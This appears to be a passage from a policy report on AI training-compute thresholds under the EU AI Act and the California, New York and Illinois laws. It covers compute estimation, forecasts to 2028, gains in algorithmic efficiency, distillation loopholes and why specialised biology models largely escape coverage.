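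It isn't clear how much of the industry's compute goes into training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used an estimate that training took about 40 per cent of AI compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, customers' queries and other uses. They note that a model built by Epoch puts the share at 90 per cent. A regulator that knew only how many chips a company owned could therefore be wrong about its training compute by more than a factor of two.

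Erben and colleagues distinguish between checking the figure a developer has declared and finding training runs that nobody declared. To check a declared figure, a regulator can compare the developer's hardware estimate with its formula estimate and ask questions if they differ widely. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large computing clusters and their owners. Cloud companies could also be required to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, as banks must identify their clients. Employees who report violations would need legal protection, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about a secret run.

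Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This uses Epoch's method for another purpose and has the same weakness. Epoch's test-score estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. A regulator relying on it might have suspected the developer of hiding most of its training compute, when the model was in fact efficient. The method can help a regulator choose which models to investigate, but its errors are far larger than the Commission's 30 per cent margin, so it can't prove a violation.

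### Forecasts to 2028

To forecast how many models will pass each threshold, Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute available for AI. They averaged a historical growth rate of 6.3 times a year with a more detailed forecast of 3.4 times, giving the forecast three times as much weight, and got about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

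The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest consistently used about 90 per cent of the compute, and models in the next size band used about 9 per cent. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run would use between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table shows the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

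| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within its 90 per cent ranges. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens the evidence. The 2024 result is a slightly better test. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the recorded value.

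Epoch's later count of 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025 fits the forecast well, since the range for the end of that year starts at 32. Two or three models have public estimates above 10^26, which is at or below the bottom of the range for 2025 and far below the 12 to 38 forecast for the end of 2026. But hardly any new estimates have appeared since mid-2025, so the low count doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

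Epoch AI made a forecast a month after Kumar and Manning, based on how much companies would invest in the largest training run. It expected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and 528 if it boomed. The two forecasts are roughly similar for the next year or so, but they aren't independent, because both extend trends from Epoch's database of notable models. That database leaves out models that companies never reveal and covers small models poorly.

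The laws may regulate more or fewer models than either forecast predicts. Kumar and Manning point out that their figures include Chinese models that may never reach the European market. They also thought that the AI Act might not apply to models released before August 2025, but those models' developers have until August 2027 to comply. Neither forecast counts companies that might take on duties of their own by modifying a covered model.

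### When ordinary models cross the threshold

Besides missing some models that deserve scrutiny, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that nobody considers especially advanced as training runs grow. On Kumar and Manning's median figures, 22 models cross 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028, but the number released each year with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run stays at about 15. So in 2028, roughly two-thirds of the newly covered models would be well behind the leaders.

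GPT-4, which is on Epoch's list, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and was the most advanced model in the world when OpenAI released it in March 2023. It is still above the EU threshold, although it used less than a twentieth of Grok 4's training compute. The American threshold will also come to cover models that are no longer among the largest. Epoch expects 10^26 operations, close to the maximum in 2025, to be about average for a notable model by 2030.

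Over-inclusion costs developers money and takes up regulators' time. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Kumar and Manning's median is right, there will be about two models above the threshold per staff member by the end of 2026. Some of those models will be obsolete or unavailable in Europe, but others will need careful testing. The Commission's staff must also read the evidence from developers who contest the presumption.

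### A new generation can take less compute

Both forecasts assume that the largest training runs will keep growing, but a developer's next model doesn't have to be bigger than its last. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and Epoch's researchers concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. Greater scale also doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked other companies' improvements in training methods.

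Those improvements take compute too. Transformer describes companies using large amounts of it on experiments to find the best training recipe before a long run. The Commission's guidelines don't count such experiments, so a company that moves compute from the final run to experiments can build a better model while reporting less compute.

Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold of 10^26. If that is right and GPT-5 took less compute, then GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, is not a frontier model under any of the three state laws. However, Epoch inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from test scores, and an error of the usual size could put the true value at 1.4 × 10^26. So it isn't certain whether either model is above or below the threshold.

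### The dispute over the European threshold

France and Germany want the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Epoch estimates that the two models from Mistral, a French company, took 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would free both from the presumption of systemic risk. No German model is on the list.

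Some people who worry about dangerous AI also want the threshold changed. Bertuzzi lists Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, among the experts who supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption. Erben and colleagues, who recommended 10^26, also wanted a twice-yearly review of how many models the threshold captures and how fast algorithms are improving. They see the regulator's limited capacity as a reason to concentrate on the most advanced models.

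Judging by the estimates for 2025, raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would be a blunt change. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. Some of the eight without figures might be too, but the total could easily have been below the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues hoped to capture. GPT-5 might have been exempt while the less advanced Grok-3 was still covered. More models have probably crossed 10^26 since then, which strengthens the case for raising the threshold, but nobody outside the companies can say how many without newer estimates.

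The Commission planned to brief member states on a possible update in September 2025. By February 2026 it had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on press coverage of an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months. He describes a conflict between keeping the rules current and letting companies know in advance which rules will apply to them.

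The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. By early October 2026 the Commission had announced no change to the threshold. The internal note also gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, which appear to be the ones the Commission would use to designate a model below the threshold. If the Commission raises the threshold before it returns to those criteria, it will rely more on a designation power that it has done little to develop.

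## Can efficiently trained small models be dangerous?

If the EU raises its threshold, more models will fall below it, and models of any given size are becoming more capable as algorithms become more efficient. When a large model has a dangerous skill, a smaller training run will probably produce the same skill later. How much protection a compute threshold gives depends on how soon that happens and on what developers and governments do in the meantime.

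### How capability gets cheaper

Some of the savings come from better algorithms. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Most of the later refinements they tested each saved less than half the compute.

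Better data may explain more of the gain in training efficiency than better model design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs aren't that different. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with text they filter or generate with other models to teach particular skills. Epoch AI isn't sure this explains the whole gain, because some studies that try to exclude such generated data still find very fast progress.

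A developer can also train a small model for much longer than scaling laws recommend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times as much compute in training. This extra training counts toward a compute threshold, but a small model can be trained for a very long time before reaching one. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, 13 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

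Distillation can reduce the count much more sharply. A large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce those probabilities. They contain more information than the single token that comes next, so the student learns more from each operation. Epoch AI, in an essay written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model. It kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher.

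Synthetic data works similarly, except that the student learns from text the teacher has written. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, and generating that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

Both methods need a capable teacher model. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has yet trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give anyone new ones at that level of compute.

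### How long a capability stays above the threshold

Estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to sixtyfold. They differ partly because the data are poor and partly because they measure different things.

The lowest well-known estimate of algorithmic progress covers only pre-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to annual factors of 1.8 to 6.3, close to the two to six in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A later calculation on updated data gave a far wider interval for the annual factor, from 1.5 to 64.

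Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from test results instead. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all of them generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

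exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k, because if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why the two differ so much. They left out distilled models because they wanted to measure what compute in the final training run contributes.

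Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, included distilled models in his estimate of how fast the compute needed to match a given level of performance fell between 2023 and 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he grouped models by their score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he tracked the smallest amount of compute that any model had needed to reach it and fitted a line to the decline. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, while an average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most fell by a factor of almost 60.

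If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability takes ln(10) / ln(r) years to move from one threshold to the other:

| Estimate | What it measures | Annual fall in compute | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× | 1.3 years |
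| Scher, median | The cheapest model to reach a known score, 2023–2025 | 16× | 0.8 years |
| Scher, weighted average | Same | 60× | 0.6 years |

Scher's kind of estimate is the most relevant to a regulator worried about a known dangerous skill, because a developer trying to reproduce the skill can use distillation, synthetic data and everything that other companies have published since the first model appeared. But Scher's method is also the noisiest. At individual scores, the annual factor ranged from 2.1 to nearly 30,000. The largest figure came from a line that starts with Grok-3. About a week after Grok-3's release, another company released a model with a similar score and a much lower compute estimate, and a week is too short for algorithmic progress to explain that difference.

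When a reader objected that inefficient models such as Grok-3 accounted for the result, Scher reran the analysis without Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may have trained newer models specifically to do well on benchmarks, and models trained to reason at length often use more compute per answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

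Prices provide a partial check on estimates of algorithmic progress. Scher cites research which found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, with algorithms accounting for roughly threefold after excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. He treats this as weak evidence for a slower rate of progress. Overall, he estimates that the compute needed to train a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, a capability that takes as much compute as the American threshold would take only as much as the European one a year later.

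GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, was the first model in Scher's data to score above 20 on the index. His trend line for the compute needed to reach that score fell 8.6-fold a year until July 2025, or about 150-fold in total. The same reduction from GPT-4's training compute would put the requirement at 1.4 × 10^23 operations, barely above the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

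### Which open-weight models fall below the thresholds

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual test case because its developer published the two inputs to the formula. The model uses 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek's post-training for R1 added 20 per cent, bringing the total to about 3.9 × 10^24, which is still below both thresholds. The table compares DeepSeek's model with other open-weight models whose training compute is known or publicly estimated.

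| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | General-purpose tier | Not a frontier model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.8 × 10^24 | General-purpose tier | Not a frontier model |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose tier | Not a frontier model |
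| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.8 × 10^23 | General-purpose tier | Not a frontier model |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 3 × 10^23 | General-purpose tier | Not a frontier model |

The last model in the table, from OpenAI, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Unless the Commission designates one of the five smaller models as posing systemic risk, its provider has only the lighter EU duties, which don't include testing for dangerous capabilities.

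Developers of mixture-of-experts models can go well beyond DeepSeek-V3 before reaching the legal compute thresholds. With the same number of active parameters, a model would need about 45 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and 450 trillion to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Doubling both the active parameters and the training data would put a model above the European threshold but at only 13 per cent of the American one.

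The two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how quickly a smaller model can catch up. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher in Scher's comparison of the finished models. The versions without post-training had very similar scores, so much of the newer model's lead probably came from training it to reason. The newer model also cost more to run, because it generated many more tokens for each answer.

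DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. To test his estimate, Scher predicted that within a year some model would score at least 65 after training with about 1.9 × 10^23 operations, with an 80 per cent interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. The reader who had criticised his method expected about 3 × 10^23, so they largely agreed about the trend. The year is now over, but few developers of 2026 models have disclosed enough about their compute to show whether the prediction was right.

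All this evidence concerns general ability. The index averages scores in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and a model can improve in all of them without becoming much better at planning an attack. It could also become much better at planning an attack while its index score barely changes. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) argues that small models trained on the right data can match large ones in narrow and possibly risky areas. In its main example, which is harmless, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 at marking out objects in images, while a general model with 3 billion scored 73.4.

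Their evidence on training compute is weaker. They describe image classifiers whose compute fell from 17.6 to 10.2 billion operations in under a year while accuracy rose. No serious training run takes so few operations, so these figures must be the number of operations needed to classify one image. They are therefore of little use in judging a threshold based on training compute.

### Counting the teacher's compute

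Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations. It then distils a student with 30 billion active parameters from this teacher, which has 300 billion, on 10 trillion tokens. Three amounts of compute contribute to the student:

- training the teacher: 2 × 10^26
- running the teacher over the 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token: 6 × 10^24
- training the student: 1.8 × 10^24

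The European Commission's guidelines exclude the teacher's training. If the Commission treats the teacher's probabilities as private synthetic data, the developer must count the other two amounts, which total 7.8 × 10^24 operations. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer could argue that only the student's training counts, since the statutes don't mention synthetic data. The student is below every threshold under either count, although more than 2 × 10^26 operations went into producing it.

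The EU's broader count is based on Recital 111 of the Act, which, as Heim and Koessler quote it, lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count towards cumulative training compute. Biden's executive order left it out, according to Epoch AI. Even the European count misses some of the work that newer methods require. For example, the developer of Kimi K2, another Chinese model, used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI doubts that rules based on counting operations capture such work neatly.

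There are practical reasons to leave the teacher's training out of the student's compute count. If every student inherited its teacher's full count, a tiny model that summarises emails would fall in the strictest tier because it learned from a large one. A company that buys a teacher's answers over the internet often cannot know how much compute was used to train the teacher. But the exemption excludes the most compute when a very capable teacher passes its skills to a much smaller model, which is also when distillation works best.

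In March 2026, New York dropped the RAISE Act's distillation clause, which would have had limited reach. At Meta's training speed and $2 per chip-hour, the clause's $5 million minimum pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The student model in the example would have cost about $2.5 million to train, so the clause would not have covered it unless the state also counted the cost of running the teacher model.

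A company that trains both the teacher and the student is still a frontier developer in the three states because of the teacher, although it doesn't have to publish a release report for the student. A rival that distils from someone else's model may never train anything near 10^26 operations, and then it has no duties under the state laws. The teacher's developer can make distillation harder by restricting access to the model, but this doesn't work once the weights are public. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its model Claude.

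### Hooker's criticism and the reply

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that it is "shortsighted" for a legislature to fix a number, because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (both quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Efficient small models are central to this argument because each one weakens the link between a fixed threshold and the risk that legislators had in mind.

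Supporters of compute-based rules accept much of this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which makes the case for regulating through compute, concedes that hardware and software progress will weaken many such measures over time. Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that her paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. They also argue that efficiency improves gradually, so regulators have time to adjust, and that using better methods is not evasion in the way that cheating on a test is.

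Heim had made a further reply with Konstantin Pilz and others in 2023. More efficient training methods help developers with small budgets catch up, but they also help those with the largest budgets move ahead. If efficiency improves sixfold, a developer with 10^24 operations can match what previously took 6 × 10^24, while a developer with 5 × 10^26 can match what would have taken 3 × 10^27. The second developer still has 500 times as much compute. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, should therefore appear first in the largest models, which a threshold can catch.

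Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for this. Earlier work estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They extrapolate that most of the gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more as compute grows. If so, efficiency gains have favoured large developers, and the developer with 5 × 10^26 operations would pull further ahead.

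The study's experiments used tiny models, though, with at most 29 million parameters. Its conclusions about runs of 10^23 operations therefore depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, as Epoch AI notes. The study also didn't test better data experimentally or include post-training, and small developers may gain just as much from those.

The reply also assumes that everyone uses equally good methods. A developer with better methods can train a more capable model than one with more compute. GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model when it came out, although it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 and may fall below California's threshold. The reply supports an actual law only if the law's threshold is low enough to cover the most capable models, not just those trained with the most compute. In 2025 the European threshold met that condition more comfortably than the American one.

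### When a dangerous skill has already spread

Even if every dangerous skill first appears in a covered model, other developers can later reproduce it with too little compute to be covered. Suppose a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, about as many as Grok 4, has such a skill. Another developer could reproduce the skill below the American threshold once the compute needed falls fivefold. That takes about 18 months at the slowest of the four rates, 11 months at the sixfold rate, and between five and seven months at Scher's rates. Falling below the European threshold takes from about one year to three and a half.

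During that time, the first developer can test the model, restrict who uses it and warn the authorities. Society can also prepare, so a skill that is alarming when it first appears may be manageable later. This argument is plausible for some cyberattacks, if defenders use the large model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have a cheap model of their own. It is less convincing where defences take years to build, as with stockpiles of a new vaccine.

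Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers what happens if the preparation fails. He is a colleague of Scher's who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He defines dangerous models broadly, to include those that could help someone build a more dangerous successor. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few chips are needed to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. Even if the developer keeps them private, it has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy.

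Barnett concludes that governments would then have to monitor how people run models, which is far harder than monitoring how companies train them. More efficient training adds to the difficulty because more groups can train the model themselves without obtaining a copy. He warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. His preferred response includes limiting research that makes training more efficient, which none of the laws with compute thresholds attempts to do.

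Hooker's critics are therefore right about where to look for new dangers, but a fixed compute threshold does not keep tracking the same danger, as Hooker argues. The laws reflect the first point by requiring large developers to examine their newest models. But suppose a developer finds a dangerous skill, and a year later a small company releases a model with the same skill, trained with a tenth of the compute. The state laws don't require the small company to test for that skill, even though everyone in the field may know by then what to look for.

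## Do the thresholds cover specialised biology models?

These laws apply only to models that can do many different kinds of work, such as language models, and most biological design models are too specialised to qualify. They learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict protein shapes, design enzymes and develop vaccines. Some experts fear that malicious users could also use them to design more harmful pathogens. The known examples were all trained with less compute than the EU and US thresholds, but even a much larger one would probably not be covered because of its specialisation.

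### Why compute is a weaker guide in biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A developer can train a model on proteins much as it would on text, by hiding some of the letters and having the model predict them from the rest. According to Latent Space, a technology podcast, models trained this way also learn about structure and function, including properties they weren't explicitly trained on. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, handles sequence, structure and function together, so a user can enter what is known about a protein and the model predicts the rest. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a similarly broad model for genomes.

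Other biology models are specialised for a single task. AlphaFold 2, for instance, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Epoch AI found that training the largest protein language models, such as ESM3, takes about ten times as much compute as training the largest specialised models.

Extra compute does help biology models. The podcast reports that what these models learn improves predictably with scale, and xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, beat one with 15 billion on most benchmark tasks. But Ali Madani, who runs the protein-design company Profluent, told Fortune (2025) that the scaling laws his company found are mostly about training data. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* also concludes that data limit progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse.

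A biology model's risk depends partly on its training data, which determine which parts of biology it learns. The developers of Evo 2 and of the open-weight version of ESM3 left out certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Excluding such data can change the risk a great deal while barely changing the operation count. Biology models also vary far more in design and purpose than language models do, so Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, expects compute to be a less reliable sign of danger for them. He thinks most of these tools pose limited risks, so a regulator has to identify the few that pose greater ones.

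### The executive order's separate threshold

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* set a separate threshold for any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data". At 10^23 operations, it was a thousandth of the order's general threshold.

Very few models were above the threshold. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found only xTrimoPGLM-100B, at about 6 × 10^23, though more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Halstead later listed three: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Of these, an American reporting duty would probably have covered only ESM3 in practice. Galactica probably shouldn't count, since it is a language model that learned mostly from text, and xTrimoPGLM-100B came from Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese company, so the duty would have been hard to enforce.

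The word "primarily" created a loophole, as Epoch AI pointed out at the time. A general model trained with 10^25 operations is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens. The main public databases held about seven billion protein sequences, or about two trillion tokens at an average of 300 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid. A developer could have included all of them in a ten-trillion-token training set that was still four-fifths text. The model might have matched a specialised one at biology, but the developer would not have had to report it until its training compute reached 10^26 operations.

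The threshold also picked out some of the more careful developers. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) found that fewer than 3 per cent of more than 360 biology models had any safeguards, and that the most capable ones, such as ESM3, tended to have more. A reporting duty for the largest models would have given the government the least information about developers of smaller models, whom it already knew least about.

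Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the biology threshold too. California, New York and Illinois copied the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but not its biology threshold, and the AI Act never had an equivalent.

### Too small for the laws in force

ESM3 comes in three sizes, and only the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, is open-weight. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.07 × 10^24 operations to this version, but the figure almost certainly belongs to the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, the smallest model would need 127 trillion tokens to use that much compute, or about 165 passes through the 771 billion tokens in its training data. The largest would need 1.8 trillion tokens, or between two and three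 passes. A single pass by the smallest model takes about 6.5 × 10^21 operations.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Revoked biology threshold, 10^23 | EU, 10^25 | California, New York, Illinois, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times above | 4.5 times below | 45 times below |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times above | 9 times below | 93 times below |
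| xTrimoPGLM-100B | About 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above | 17 times below | 170 times below |
| ESM3, open-weight version | About 6.5 × 10^21 for one pass | 15 times below | 1,500 times below | 15,000 times below |

The only ESM3 model that anybody can download was below even the threshold written for biology, if the estimate of its training compute is roughly right. EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions only through its own online service, which filters requests for safety.

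The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on about 9.3 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took about twice as many operations as training the largest ESM3 model. Reaching 10^25 operations would have taken about 42 trillion tokens.

Biology models may eventually reach the thresholds. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest protein language models had grown 3.7-fold a year since 2021, with a range of 2.0 to 6.0. At the central rate, a successor to the 2024 model ESM3 would have reached 10^25 after about 20 months, by early 2026. Epoch AI's newer database, which covers models released since September 2024, lists no biology model that large. Growth has probably slowed, although pharmaceutical companies may have large models they haven't described publicly.

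### Too specialised for the laws in force

Even if the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold to 10^23, ESM3 would probably not be covered, because the systemic-risk tier includes only general-purpose models, which the AI Act requires to show "significant generality". ESM3 performs several tasks, including designing proteins, predicting their structure and labelling their function, but all of them concern proteins. The Act doesn't say whether breadth within a single field is enough.

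The European Commission's guidelines strongly suggest that the thresholds do not cover specialised biology models. Under the guidelines, whether a model counts as general-purpose depends on its training compute and on what it generates, and the qualifying outputs do not include proteins. The Commission gave priority to language because it believes that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across an unusually wide range of subjects. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines exclude specialised models, such as those for weather forecasting or gaming, even when their training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues think protein models closely resemble these excluded models.

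Qureshi and colleagues also find support in the Act for the opposite reading. The recital about models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data could cover even the smallest ESM3 model. Another recital lists lower barriers to developing weapons, including biological ones, among the systemic risks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even so, the researchers conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

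Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model below the threshold. It mentions "biological sequences" as a type of input and output, which suggests that the drafters had biology in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so this criterion may never apply to a model that handles nothing except biological sequences.

The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems don't fill the gap either. They depend on what a system's developer intends it for, and as Halstead points out, nobody who develops these tools intends them for weapons.

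The American state laws have a similar requirement. California's SB 53 covers only foundation models, which it defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. New York and Illinois use nearly the same words. A company could argue that a protein model falls outside this definition because it produces only one kind of output. No court has had to consider this, because no known biology model comes close to the compute threshold.

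To cover specialised biology models, a legislature would have to both lower the compute threshold and drop the generality requirement. Only lowering the threshold to 10^23 would bring in hundreds of language models but hardly any biology models, and no models would be added if the legislature only dropped the generality requirement.

### How dangerous the tools are

Developers of general-purpose models look for dangerous skills by red-teaming, which means trying to get a model to produce harmful output. Halstead warns that red-teaming biology models could itself be dangerous. Chatbot testers usually check whether the model will repeat harmful information that experts already know. A biology model might produce something new, and confirming that it worked could require a hazardous experiment. The safety testing that the EU requires in its strict tier would therefore need careful adjustment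 for these models. Halstead suggests that governments start by reviewing what scientists have already published about each tool.

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have since made a broad assessment of this sort, the Global Risk Index, described in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They narrowed these to 57 of the most advanced, rated each on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on how mature and available it was, and combined the ratings into one score.

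RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools (23 per cent) "Red", which indicates high concern. It rated 15 "Amber", which means they needed case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60 per cent of the Red tools were open source, so at least eight of the 13 could no longer be recalled.

These proportions apply only to the 57 finalists, which the researchers chose because they were advanced, so the share of worrying tools among all 1,131 is probably much lower. The index identifies tools to examine more closely, and a Red rating does not prove that anyone could cause harm with the tool. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools it rated. The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether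 the Red tools took more compute than the others. Zakaria says only that many such tools need modest computing resources and open data.

Only 2.5 per cent of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's newer database had a documented risk assessment. Of the leading language models, 95 per cent had safeguards, compared with 1.4 per cent of the rest. Most of the rest may not need safeguards, and universities, which built the majority, have a strong tradition of sharing their work openly. But no law with a compute threshold requires anyone to find out which of these models need safeguards.

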